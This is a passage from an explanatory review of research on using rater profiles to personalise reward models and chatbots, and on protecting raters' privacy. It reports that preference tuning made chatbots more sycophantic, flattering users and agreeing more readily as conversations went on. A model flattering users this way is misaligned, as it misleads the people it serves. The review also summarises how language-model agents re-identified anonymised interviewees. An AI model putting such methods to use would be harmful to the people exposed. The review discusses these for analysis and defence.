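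Some of the differences may come from the training process. When the researchers added only the rater's gender, the error rose from 0.88 to 1.0. A model can learn to ignore a useless word, so an increase that large suggests the error can change by 0.1 for reasons unrelated to the profile's content. The improvement from demographics alone was 0.09, slightly less than that.

The identifier's poor result seems to contradict the name-tag explanation, because an identifier should have worked at least as well as a profile. A good explanation, from Fleisig and colleagues, is that their language model uses meaningful text better than arbitrary numbers. They compare their results with those of a 2022 model by Gordon and colleagues, which handles identifiers differently. On the same dataset, adding identifiers to demographics reduced that model's error from 0.81 to 0.61, so knowing who the rater was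 helped a great deal once the model could use the information.

Zhang and Çöltekin argue in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) that earlier studies failed because they used too few attributes, or used models that needed more labels per rater than the studies had. Their method turns a rater's full set of attributes into a list of numbers. During training, it moves two raters' numbers closer together when the raters agree on a text's label, and further apart when they disagree. They tested it on one hate speech dataset and on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data.

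The main result is a rise in F1 for hate speech from 0.415 to 0.725, compared with a simple model that uses only the text. But the size of the gain depends heavily on which program converted the text into numbers for the model.

| Text encoder | Hate speech: text only | Hate speech: with profile | Toxicity: text only | Toxicity: with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
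| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

With BERT or RoBERTa, the hate speech gain shrinks to about 0.01, less than the variation between repeated runs. The toxicity gain is steadier, at 0.03 to 0.04. So most of the headline improvement comes from comparing against an unusually weak text-only model. That model also learned from majority labels, while the others learned from individual ones, so the comparison changes two things at once.

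The study split its data into training and test sets by text. Only one of the 2,316 hate speech raters was missing from the training data. For the toxicity data, the published totals suggest that about a third of the test raters, roughly 900 people, were new. Scoring them separately would have directly tested whether the profiles work for new raters, but the main results combine new and known raters.

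Zhang and Çöltekin also found that raters with the same education or politics had similar lists of numbers, and take this as a sign that those attributes are linked to labels. This is weak evidence, because the method computes the numbers from the attributes. Two raters who share most of their attributes would get similar numbers even if the labels were random. Repeating the analysis with shuffled profiles would show how much of the similarity depends on the labels.

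### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree less once they are sorted by whether the model had already seen the test raters' labels.

| Study | Rater information | Test raters | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | One attribute at a time | Known | No |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Four attributes | Known | Yes, mostly for unique profiles |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Four attributes | Held out | Hardly at all |
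| Jiang and colleagues | Demographics and attitudes | Known | Depended on the model |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Demographics and survey answers | Nearly all known | Yes |
| Zhang and Çöltekin | Eight or so attributes | Mostly known | Yes, but the gain varied widely |
| Sorensen and colleagues | 5 to 20 attributes | Held out | Clearly only for political opinions |
| Chen and colleagues | Attributes and stated preferences | Held out | No, or very slightly |

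The clear gains from demographics are nearly all in studies with known raters. Adding attributes strengthens this pattern, because each extra question makes a profile more likely to be unique to one rater. Just 3 options for gender, 8 for age, 6 for ethnicity and 4 for education give 576 possible profiles, more than the number of raters in most of these datasets. A model tested on known raters would therefore improve with richer combinations of attributes even if the improvement had nothing to do with raters' experience. Zhang and Çöltekin may still be right that richer combinations capture more of a person's experience.

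The opinion survey shows that profiles can work for people who weren't in the training data, but its profiles included a question closely related to what the model had to predict. Fleisig and colleagues' question about whether toxic comments are a problem is also closely related to the labels being predicted, so some of their gain could well remain when the model is tested on new raters. Someone with access to the data could check this fairly easily by repeating the experiment with the raters, rather than the comments, divided between training and testing.

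Most of this evidence concerns ratings of how offensive, polite or unsafe a text is. The main evidence on choices between ordinary chatbot responses comes from PRISM, where each rater held only about six conversations, on subjects they chose themselves. A dataset like Community Alignment, in which many people judge the same deliberately varied responses, would be a fairer test of whether stated values predict choices.

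A builder who runs this test needs many held-out raters. With about 1,300, Chen and colleagues could measure the effect of demographics to within 0.3 percentage points. With 200, the margin would be about 0.75 points, small enough to detect a gain of two points but not one of half a point. The builder should also make the model without profiles as strong as possible before comparing it to one with profiles, since a profile can easily appear to help a model that hasn't yet learned what most people like.

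## Training reward models with rater profiles

Profiles improve predictions only a little, so a developer might reasonably train just a pooled reward model. A developer who still wants to use profiles has to let the model score the same response differently for different people. This needs only a small change to the formula, but training the model well takes a lot of data, and a chatbot trained this way can flatter or stereotype its users.

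### A reward that depends on the rater

The conditioned version of the Bradley-Terry formula is:

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u))

Here x is the prompt and u is the rater's profile. The loss is the same as before, except that each label comes with its rater's profile.

Suppose response A is blunt, response B is gentle, and A is more accurate, which adds 0.5 to its reward for every rater. For a rater whose profile states a preference for bluntness, A gains another 1.0 and leads by 1.5, so the formula gives an 82 per cent chance that the rater picks A. For a rater whose profile states a preference for gentleness, B gains 1.0 instead, so B leads by 0.5 and the chance of picking A falls to 38 per cent.

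A rater's profile can help a reward model predict preferences only if it changes one response's reward more than the other's. If the profile shows only that the rater scores generously, the model might add 2 to both rewards, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. Some of the evidence from toxicity ratings has this problem. DICES raters differed mainly in how strict they were, which helps predict whether someone will call a single response unsafe but not which of two responses they will choose.

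There are four main ways to build such a model.

| Route | Data it needs | What an unknown user gets | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each group | Many labels from every group | The model for the group they name, or a pooled one | Small groups lack labels, and members disagree |
| Profile text as input | A written profile for every label | Personal scores once they fill in a form | The model ignores the text or stereotypes the user |
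| A learned vector for each rater | Several labels from each rater | A generic vector until they label some responses | Too few labels to fit the vector |
| Scoring rules written from stated values | Criteria for each prompt, scored by raters | Scores based on the crowd's average opinion | A new prompt has no criteria |

### Separate models for groups

Ali and colleagues used their raters' scores to train separate models for women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They tuned the models with DPO, repeated this with seven base models, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

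Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings. Models tuned on White raters' ratings outscored those tuned on Black raters' ratings by about the same amount. Models tuned on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those tuned on men's. All three differences were statistically significant.

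Models tuned on Black raters' ratings may have scored lower because Black raters had given the responses higher scores for emotional awareness than White raters had. When raters approve of more responses, the model learns a lower standard. The result doesn't show that Black raters care less about emotional awareness, or that they would dislike the models tuned on their ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by the same standard, and the study did not have each group judge the models tuned on its own ratings.

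How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untuned model, while training on the majority vote reduced it by 15.8. That 8.4-point difference is more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal about toxicity, with alphas between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model trained on conservatives' ratings, for example, still combines different opinions.

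Training a separate model for each rater would avoid that pooling, but few raters provide enough labels. *EXACT* (2026) tried this with samples of ten PRISM raters, who had about 20 comparisons each. Average accuracy with three base models was 55, 59 and 50 per cent, and guessing would have given 50.

### Profile text as an input

Researchers can also give a language model the profile as text before the prompt. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of PRISM's profiles one at a time. They asked OpenAI's o3 model, with no training for the task, to pick the response each rater had preferred in a 15 per cent sample of the data.

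| Information about the rater | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.42% |
| Self-description, including values | 63.22% |
| Demographics | 63.34% |
| Importance scores for seven traits | 63.63% |
| A description that o3 inferred | 64.02% |
| Written instructions for an AI | 64.24% |
| Inferred description, instructions and importance scores | 66.17% |

The previous section left open whether a language model could get more from PRISM's self-descriptions than a program that measures similarity in meaning. In this test, the self-descriptions added 0.8 points and the instructions for an AI added 1.8. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, but its other PRISM results mostly have standard errors of 0.5 to 0.9 points, so the smaller gains could be noise.

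The importance scores may also give o3 an unfair advantage. The paper calls them "choice attributes", PRISM's name for the scores raters gave after a conversation. If they are those scores, a developer would not have them in advance, and the 66.17 per cent result is somewhat optimistic.

An untrained judge is a weak baseline, so we should also test whether a profile still helps once a model has learned from everyone's labels. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh et al., 2025) built a difficult test from 723 PRISM raters, keeping prompts that left room for personal taste and pairs of responses on which five AI judges disagreed. The table shows accuracy for Llama models of three sizes.

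| Method | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Untrained judge with demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Pooled reward model | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Pooled reward model with inferred descriptions | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |

Adding rater demographics raised the smallest judge's accuracy by about 3 points and had no effect on the largest judge's. Training on everyone's labels added 9 to 11 points. Adding rater descriptions to the trained reward models changed accuracy by about a point at most, well within the margin of error.

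These inferred value descriptions were not very specific to the individual. When GPT-4o-mini compared the largest model's descriptions with what raters had said they wanted from an AI, it rated 56 per cent of the true pairs a strong match, compared with about 47 per cent of random pairs. Self-reports might work better in a trained reward model, but the gains for o3 suggest the improvement would be small.

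P-GenRM, a more elaborate reward model, reads a rater's earlier choices, writes a description of their preferences and a weighted list of criteria for the current prompt, and then scores each response. On Ryan and colleagues' PRISM test, the version with 8 billion parameters was right 65.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.3 per cent for a pooled model of the same size. Averaging over several lists of criteria, including some for similar raters, raised this to 68.1 per cent. But the pooled model doesn't write out its reasoning before scoring, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from information about the rater.

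A model can also have good overall accuracy but poor results for small groups. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) tuned a small Llama model on pooled labels from PRISM and from Community Alignment. They measured how much more probable the model made each chosen response than the rejected one. In both datasets, this margin tended to be smaller for the education groups with the fewest labels. They sampled only 425 test comparisons per dataset, so the estimates for the smallest groups are rough. Still, a developer can easily report the average across groups as well as across labels, even if the model never uses a profile.

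### Tests that build in the answer

Some studies report much larger gains from profiles because the labels were created from those profiles. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models without a profile reached 70 to 75 per cent accuracy, and a judge given the user's true criteria reached 98 to 99 per cent. Those criteria define which response counts as correct, so the second figure is a ceiling and doesn't show how well a real person's self-description would work.

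A result "on PRISM" may not involve PRISM's labels. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) had GPT-4o role-play PRISM's 1,500 raters based on their attributes, producing about 110,000 simulated choices. Since GPT-4o was given each profile before choosing, the profiles were bound to help predict the choices. *Drift* (2025) points out that PRISM's real raters may not have acted on their stated profiles.

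### A learned vector for each rater

The developer can also skip the questionnaire and learn a short list of numbers, or vector, from each rater's labels. *LoRe* (2025) trains a handful of reward functions that all raters have in common. A rater's own reward is a weighted average of them:

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) × r₁(x, y) + w₂(u) × r₂(x, y) + …

Here y is a response, and each rater's weights add up to 1. Suppose there are two functions, one that gives higher scores to detailed responses and one that gives higher scores to short ones. The detailed response A scores 2 on the first function and 0 on the second, and the short response B scores 0 and 1. For a rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A's reward is 1.6 and B's is 0.2, so the chance of choosing A is 80 per cent. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.7, so the rater is slightly more likely to choose B. In practice, the learned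 functions have no names, so it isn't immediately clear what a weight means.

For a new user, the developer keeps the reward functions fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far fewer labels than training a model. The weights are still uncertain when there are few labels, so *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates a range of plausible weights for each user.

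Such methods have not done well so far on PRISM's real labels. Ryan and colleagues tested three methods that learn from a rater's earlier choices. These were 54 to 58 per cent accurate, below the pooled reward models at every size. The comparison favoured the pooled models, though, because they could train on data that the researchers had filtered out for the other methods.

### Tuning a chatbot directly

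PRISM-X used learned vectors too, but without a separate reward model. Its personalised objective, called P-DPO, tunes the chatbot on each rater's labels directly. It first gives each response y a score:

s(y, u) = β × ln(π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x))

The loss for a rater who chose A over B is then:

loss = −α × ln σ(s(A, u) − s(B, u)) − (1 − α) × ln σ(s(A, u₀) − s(B, u₀))

- π(y | x, u) is the probability that the chatbot in training writes response y to prompt x with the rater's vector u in place.
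- π₀(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, which has no vector.
- β sets how strongly a change in these probabilities affects the score, which keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the starting model.
- u₀ is a generic vector that every rater's labels help to train.
- α, between 0 and 1, divides the training between the rater's own vector and the generic one.

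Suppose β is 0.1. With the rater's vector, the chatbot is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write A and half as likely to write B. A's score exceeds B's by 0.1 × ln(20 / 0.5), or 0.37, which gives a 59 per cent chance of choosing A and a loss of 0.53. With the generic vector, the chatbot is 5 times as likely as the starting model to write A and just as likely to write B. The difference is 0.16, the chance 54 per cent and the loss 0.62. If α is 0.5, the total loss is about 0.57.

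The vector works like ten invented words placed before the prompt, and training adjusts their meaning. As in LoRe, each rater's vector is a weighted mixture of shared components. An unknown user gets the generic vector. The chatbot receives only an identifier for each rater, without demographics or stated values, so this design tests what past labels add rather than what a profile adds.

A separate reward model would have been more flexible, because a developer can use one to score responses from any chatbot, filter training data or check for groups whose preferences it predicts badly. Direct tuning is simpler but produces only the chatbot. A developer can test a reward model by measuring how well it predicts people's choices between existing responses, but a tuned chatbot writes new responses, so the developer has to ask people whether they like them.

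### What the returning raters preferred

Kirk and colleagues put that question to PRISM's 530 returning raters. Each person compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- an untuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct
- the same model after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM labels (pooled tuning)
- the same model after P-DPO, with the person's own vector (individual tuning)
- an untuned Llama model whose prompt included information about the person (profile prompting)

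For profile prompting, the researchers randomly assigned people to either the 8-billion-parameter model or a 70-billion-parameter one. The prompt contained the person's demographics, either alone or with a summary GPT-4o had written from their PRISM answers, conversations and labels.

People held four rounds of conversations. In one they could discuss anything, and the others were about their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote one opening prompt, saw responses from all four chatbots and chose a favourite. They then talked to every chatbot for at least two minutes in total before ranking and rating them.

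| Model | Chosen first after the opening prompt | Final rating compared with the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – |
| Profile prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Pooled tuning accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Individual tuning added a further 1.5 points out of 100, a statistically significant gain. For opening choices, its advantage over pooled tuning just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054), and for final rankings it was clearly not significant (p = 0.31). When asked what they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription, people offered 43 cents more for individual tuning and 33 cents more for pooled tuning than for the untuned model.

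Both tuned models kept their lead in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a subject PRISM had not assigned its raters. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled tuning may already personalise to some extent, because people who ask about similar things often like similar answers.

Profile prompting did worse than no personalisation. The average rating was 52 out of 100 for prompts with demographics alone, 59 for prompts with the GPT-4o summary, and 65 for individual tuning. The researchers used fairly small models and did not optimise the prompts, so the latest chatbots could well make better use of the same information.

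People could not reliably tell which chatbot was personalised to them. In 79 per cent of trials, they picked the same response as their favourite and as the most personalised, although their favourite could not have been the most personalised when it came from the untuned or pooled model. Users' sense that a response feels personal is therefore not evidence that personalisation works.

### Length and flattery

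The tuned models' advantage came partly from their longer responses. Their opening responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untuned model and 262 for profile prompting. An extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a response being someone's first choice.

By a rough calculation, the tuned models' extra 49 characters alone would multiply the odds by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25. The observed figures were 1.46 for individual tuning and 1.31 for pooled tuning. The profile-prompted model's missing 44 characters would multiply the odds by 0.82, close to the observed 0.80. So the profile itself may have done little harm, and people may just have disliked the shorter answers.

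The researchers' own adjustment for length is consistent with this. After the adjustment, profile prompting's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, and most of pooled tuning's advantage disappeared, but individual tuning kept a significant lead over the untuned model. This suggests that the vectors do more than lengthen responses, though it doesn't show that the benefit depends on matching the vector to the rater. A fifth chatbot using another rater's vector would have been a good control.

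Tuning also made the chatbots more sycophantic, meaning they agreed too readily, flattered people and avoided contradicting them. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score every chatbot's side of the conversations on scales from 1 to 10.

| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points for each step up |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.3 |
| Acting like a friend or companion | +0.63 | 1.1 |

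Multiplying the two columns suggests that the extra specificity added about 2.2 rating points and the extra sycophancy about 1.1. These are correlations, so the true effects may differ. One simple explanation is that PRISM's raters had rewarded some flattery along with useful detail, and the training increased both.

Both kinds of tuning had this effect, so a developer can't avoid it by leaving out profiles. But profiles could make it worse, because a model that knows a user's politics can flatter them more precisely. Ryan and colleagues give a similar warning. PRISM-X also found that sycophancy builds up over a conversation. When a person became more agreeable, the chatbot tended to become more agreeable in its next message, and the reverse was also true. A rater who judges a single response can't see this, so a developer needs to check longer conversations as well.

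### Scoring rules written by raters

People can see from a list of criteria why one response gets a higher reward than another, which they can't see from a vector of numbers. Hitzig and colleagues built CoVal from the criteria that raters had judged for Collective Alignment 1. Raters saw six criteria for each prompt, scored each one from −10 (the response should avoid this) to +10 (the response should do this), and could add their own. After the researchers removed unclear and irrelevant criteria, about 15,000 remained for 986 prompts.

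The dataset has two versions. CoVal-full keeps all these criteria, including ones that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one rater wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt.

In CoVal-full, a criterion that a response meets contributes

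average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

to its score. The developer adds up these contributions and divides by the highest achievable total. One of the prompts asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The criteria below resemble some of those for that prompt, but the numbers are invented.

| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites real trials of the policy | +6 | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
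| Gives arguments on both sides | +5 | 16 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Implies that poor people are lazy | −8 | 16 | −8 × 2 = −16 |
| Explains where the idea came from | +9 | 1 | 9 × 1 = 9 |

The highest possible total is 12 + 10 + 9 = 31. A response that meets only the first two criteria scores 22 / 31, or 0.71. If it also implies that poor people are lazy, its score falls to 6 / 31, or 0.19. Scoring is simpler in CoVal-core, where a response that meets three of the four criteria scores 0.75.

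The fourth root limits how much a criterion gains from having many raters, so 16 raters count only twice as much as one. In the example, a criterion that one enthusiast added is worth 9 points, nearly as much as a criterion that 16 people rated at +5. Raters never saw the criteria that others added, so the dataset doesn't show whether anyone else agreed with them.

Hitzig and colleagues tested CoVal scores on 140 prompts with 982 raters, 685 from the original study and 297 new. Each ranked three responses to a prompt: the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be generally more helpful. Both returning and new raters preferred the response with the higher CoVal score in a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons. Agreement with the crowd's combined ordering was 0.75 for CoVal-full and 0.76 for CoVal-core, where chance would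 give 0.5.

These results are consistent, because a score can match the crowd's order and still be wrong about the many individuals who disagree with it.

The test was rather favourable to CoVal because one response in three had been written to meet the criteria. The result therefore partly shows that people like responses rewritten in this way. On the four responses from the original study, agreement with the crowd's order was only 0.61 for CoVal-full and 0.58 for CoVal-core, even though those responses varied more in their CoVal scores, which should have made them easier to order. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two tests directly, but the lower figures may better indicate how well CoVal predicts the crowd's order for responses that weren't written to meet the criteria.

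CoVal's scores currently use the crowd's average ratings, so they are not personalised. A developer could recalculate them from one group's ratings, or from one person's ratings for the criteria that person rated. Anyone who objects to the result can find the criterion responsible, remove it and see whether the order changes, which is much harder with a learned vector. However, a model trained to maximise such scores may learn to write long, checklist-like answers, and every new prompt needs its own criteria. Hitzig and colleagues recommend CoVal mainly for diagnosis and research.

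### Preferences generated from a values survey

All the datasets so far depend on people who judged AI responses. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to do without such raters. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, a set of interviews with representative samples in 92 countries about matters such as family, work and religion. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 of these countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

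A language model received a respondent's demographics and their answers to a group of related questions. It then wrote a realistic request to a chatbot, a response that fitted the person's answers and another that contradicted them. For a respondent who had ranked family above leisure, the model might write a request for advice about a free weekend. Repeating this yielded about 500,000 artificial preferences.

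The researchers tuned a separate Llama model for each of five countries and scored its advice on 900 dilemmas. They compared the scores with an older study of middle managers that had placed each country on nine cultural dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy. Tuning reduced the models' average error against these profiles by between 15.7 per cent for Japan and 27.7 per cent for India. Telling the untuned model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3 per cent.

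The survey answers themselves seem to have helped reduce the error. In a smaller comparison for India, PLURAL data reduced it by 18.1 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for the same amount of data that the researchers generated in the same way from fictional personas.

People from three of the countries also compared PLURAL's models with the untuned one. In India (72 per cent) and Japan (71 per cent), they were more likely to call PLURAL's response typical of their country's values. Brazil's figure of 58 per cent was not significantly above chance. The researchers chose the dilemmas on which the models differed most, so ordinary conversations would show smaller differences. They also asked only about typical values, so the results don't show whether these people would want such a chatbot themselves.

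The five models preserved only about 18 per cent of the variation between the five countries' profiles, so much of the improvement could be a change common to all five models. The loss seems to occur mainly in training, because a simple classifier could still identify a respondent's country from the artificial preferences 78 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. Training the models to imitate the preferred responses, without using the rejected ones, preserved 30 per cent of the variation.

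PLURAL is a cheap way to cover countries where builders can't easily recruit raters. But its labels are choices derived from stated values, so they can't reveal the kind of gap between stated values and actual choices that PRISM's raters showed.

### How a small majority becomes a stereotype

Reward training can exaggerate a difference between groups even when the reward model describes it accurately. Suppose 60 per cent of religious raters prefer a reply to grief that mentions faith, and 40 per cent prefer one that doesn't. The reward for the first reply is then higher by 0.41 for anyone whose profile lists them as religious. A chatbot trained only to maximise reward would mention faith to all of them, which is wrong for two in five. The penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting model reduces this effect, but training still pushes towards the majority's choice.

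Country-tuned models carry the same risk. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot defaulting to a country's average values may stereotype its users, while one that ignores national differences may erase them. Their data also include views that many developers would refuse to train on. If a respondent said men have more right to a job than women, the pipeline generated a preferred response defending that position.

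One approach is to represent each demographic group by several opinions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, had a language model write multiple viewpoints for each group, then averaged the survey answers the model predicted from them. The predictions were 8 to 26 per cent closer to real national answers than those of an earlier method with one model per community. This works for estimating how opinion divides in a country, but doesn't help a chatbot that has to give one person one answer. The viewpoints may also be the language model's stereotypes.

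Asking users for their preference directly is usually better than asking about an attribute. "Would you like me to mention faith?" takes a few seconds to answer and works for religious users whether or not they want faith mentioned. A developer who asks "What is your religion?" still has to guess which they prefer.

### Who decides which profile applies

A developer can let users describe themselves or can infer a profile from their behaviour. PRISM-X's participants preferred the first approach. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 74 to methods that rely on explicit ratings or stated preferences, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits. They found chat history useful but thought it gave them less control.

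Inferring a user's profile also creates practical problems. Several people may use one account, and someone who wants blunt criticism of a business plan may want gentleness after a bereavement. A wrong guess is hard to correct if the user doesn't know the chatbot made it. Users should therefore be able to see their profile, change it and turn it off, with the generic vector or pooled model as the default.

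Even a profile that the user has approved can't settle every case. One of CoVal's prompts comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". CoVal-core's criteria include affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Some parents who send this request would want the opposite, and a reward model conditioned on their values would favour giving it to them. The child, who might be gay, has no profile in the conversation. A developer has to decide in advance which parts of a response a profile may change, such as its tone or examples, and which should stay the same for everyone, such as its facts and its protections for other people.

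## Protecting raters' privacy

A developer who trains on profiles has to store each rater's answers with their labels, and a builder who publishes the dataset gives both to anyone who downloads it. Builders normally replace names with arbitrary identifiers, such as "user123". This pseudonymisation keeps a casual reader from seeing who said what, but it doesn't stop someone who already knows a few things about a rater from finding that rater's row.

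Raters' conversations can contain sensitive information. Kirk and colleagues describe PRISM's conversations as "highly personal", with raters discussing abortion, religion, immigration, disputes at work and intimate relationships. A relative, an employer or a hostile government could use some of this to harm a rater.

### Finding a rater who has no name

A rare combination of attributes can be enough to identify a rater. If a dataset contains only one Muslim woman over 65 with a doctorate who lives in Iceland, a neighbour who knows that she takes online surveys can find her row and read the rest of it.

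Free text can identify someone even when it contains no name or address. A rater might describe their values by writing that they run the only bakery in their village and hope their daughters will take it over. Conversations can also identify a rater, for example when they ask for advice about a dispute with a particular employer. A rater might also post a screenshot of a funny reply, and anyone who sees it can search the public file for the same words.

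The identifier makes each of these discoveries worse because it links everything the rater contributed. Someone who matches the screenshot to one conversation can follow the identifier to the rater's other conversations, religion and description of their values. In PRISM, the average rater wrote about 20 prompts of 13 words, 29 words of feedback on each of about six conversations, and two short texts in the survey. That is roughly 500 words, attached to a demographic profile.

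Experiments on a different dataset suggest how easily software can exploit such text. The AI company Anthropic interviewed 1,250 professionals about their work with AI and published the transcripts with their consent. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used language models with web search to look for published papers that matched the projects described by the scientists in this group. The method often found the right paper, which narrowed the scientist's possible identity to its authors and sometimes to one person.

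*AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 transcripts and found 43 matches (3.4 per cent) that passed several rounds of verification. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's method to the same transcripts and counted 53, including cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Neither figure is a precise measure of the risk, because the dataset doesn't record the interviewees' identities, which would be needed to check the matches.

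If 3.4 per cent of PRISM's raters were equally easy to find, that would be 51 people. The real number could well be lower, because a scientist's account of a project is much easier to match to a web page than a question about recipes. But PRISM also gives each rater's country, age and religion, which narrow the search.

### k-anonymity

K-anonymity is a common way to limit identification by attributes. A dataset is k-anonymous if each combination of attributes in it belongs to at least k people. When k is 10, someone who knows all of a rater's published attributes cannot narrow the search to fewer than ten people.

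Suppose a builder has 1,500 raters and is choosing between a detailed and a coarse version of their attributes.

| Attribute | Detailed version | Coarse version |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 6 bands | 3 bands |
| Gender | 3 categories | 2 categories |
| Ethnicity | 5 categories | Left out |
| Education | 5 levels | Left out |
| Religion | 5 categories | Left out |
| Place | 35 countries | 4 regions |
| Possible combinations | 78,750 | 24 |
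| Average raters per combination | 0.02 | 62.5 |

If raters in the detailed version were spread evenly, 98 per cent of them would have a combination of attributes that no other rater shared. Real pools are less even, so the share would be somewhat lower, but probably still a majority. Even raters with the most common attributes would share their combination with few others. For example, PRISM recruited 386 people in its US sample. If 65 per cent of them were White, 57 per cent had no religion and half were women, roughly as in PRISM as a whole, about 71 would be White, non-religious women. Dividing those 71 among six age bands and five education levels would leave two or three in each combination.

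The coarse version is much safer, but k is the number of raters in the smallest combination, not the average. If 5 per cent of the raters live in one region and 10 per cent of those are in the oldest age band, only seven or eight people fit both, or about four of each gender. To raise k to 10, a builder would have to merge categories again or remove those people.

A rater whose combination of attributes is unique in the dataset may still share it with many people outside the dataset. If the dataset includes only one White, non-religious American woman aged 25 to 34 with a degree, a stranger can't tell which of the country's many such women she is, but a friend who knows she took part can identify her record. The right minimum group size, k, therefore depends partly on who might know that someone was a rater.

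k-anonymity also has gaps. If all ten raters in a combination oppose abortion, an acquaintance learns the rater's opinion without finding the right row. And the guarantee covers only the columns that the builder counted, so a single paragraph in the rater's own words can make the row unique again.

With the coarse version, researchers can't compare religious and secular raters, reweight the pool by education or ethnicity, or tell countries apart. Regional averages can also mislead. In PRISM, 94 per cent of the Middle Eastern raters are from Israel, so results for the "Middle East" describe almost only Israelis.

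Merging small categories affects minorities most. With two gender categories, the builder has to delete non-binary raters, assign them to a gender they didn't choose, or leave gender out for everyone. PRISM's 31 Muslim raters might end up in "other religion". Its grouped ethnicity variable already puts Indigenous and Arab raters together in "Other", a category that Kirk and colleagues admit has limited real-world meaning. A builder may spend extra money recruiting people from small groups and then publish a file in which users can't identify those groups.

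### Inferring attributes from values

Someone can also infer an anonymous rater's religion or country from their other answers. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) tested this with 480 World Values Survey respondents, 40 from each of 12 countries. Language models turned each person's survey answers into descriptions of their values on 13 subjects, such as religion, migration and trust. The researchers then removed the demographic information and had a model answer the demographic questions from the descriptions alone.

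The model's average accuracy on the demographic questions ranged from 39.5 per cent in Kenya to 59.2 per cent in the UK. Country was the easiest to guess, and the model got it right for every German respondent. It did badly on education in India (7.5 per cent) and age in Kenya (10 per cent). Wang and colleagues conclude that values alone provide limited information about demographics.

For privacy, the best result matters more than the average. A random guess among the 12 countries would be right 8 per cent of the time, so a builder who deletes the country column but publishes detailed values may have done little to protect raters. But the test probably overstates the risk from a dataset like PRISM. The test's descriptions summarised answers to a long questionnaire, while a PRISM rater who writes that they value honesty and hard work could live almost anywhere.

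Raters' conversations may reveal personal information that the questionnaire doesn't collect. PRISM's survey had no question about sexual orientation, but a man who asks a chatbot for advice about his husband has disclosed his orientation. A dataset builder can't prevent this by shortening the questionnaire.

### What a trained reward model retains

A builder who never publishes the data may still release a model trained on it. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model repeatedly on different samples of raters from PRISM and Community Alignment. They scored memorisation of each label as the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice when that rater was in the training data, minus the probability it gave when the rater was held out. Probabilities of 90 and 60 per cent, for example, would give a score of 0.3.

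In Community Alignment, rater attributes were among the strongest predictors of memorisation, mostly because of raters with at most a secondary education. The model predicted these raters' choices much worse when they were held out. Nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave. The model's input contained only prompts and responses, so it must have learned this group's traits from what they wrote and chose. In PRISM, rater attributes were only modest predictors of memorisation.

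The study measured statistical associations to find out why reward models generalise badly. It did not test whether anyone could extract information about a rater. Still, if a model predicts a person's choices better after training on them, an attacker might be able to use that difference to check whether the person was a rater. The attacker would already need to know some of the person's prompts and choices, so the danger is greatest when the dataset is secret and participation is sensitive, as in a study of people with HIV.

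### What European law requires

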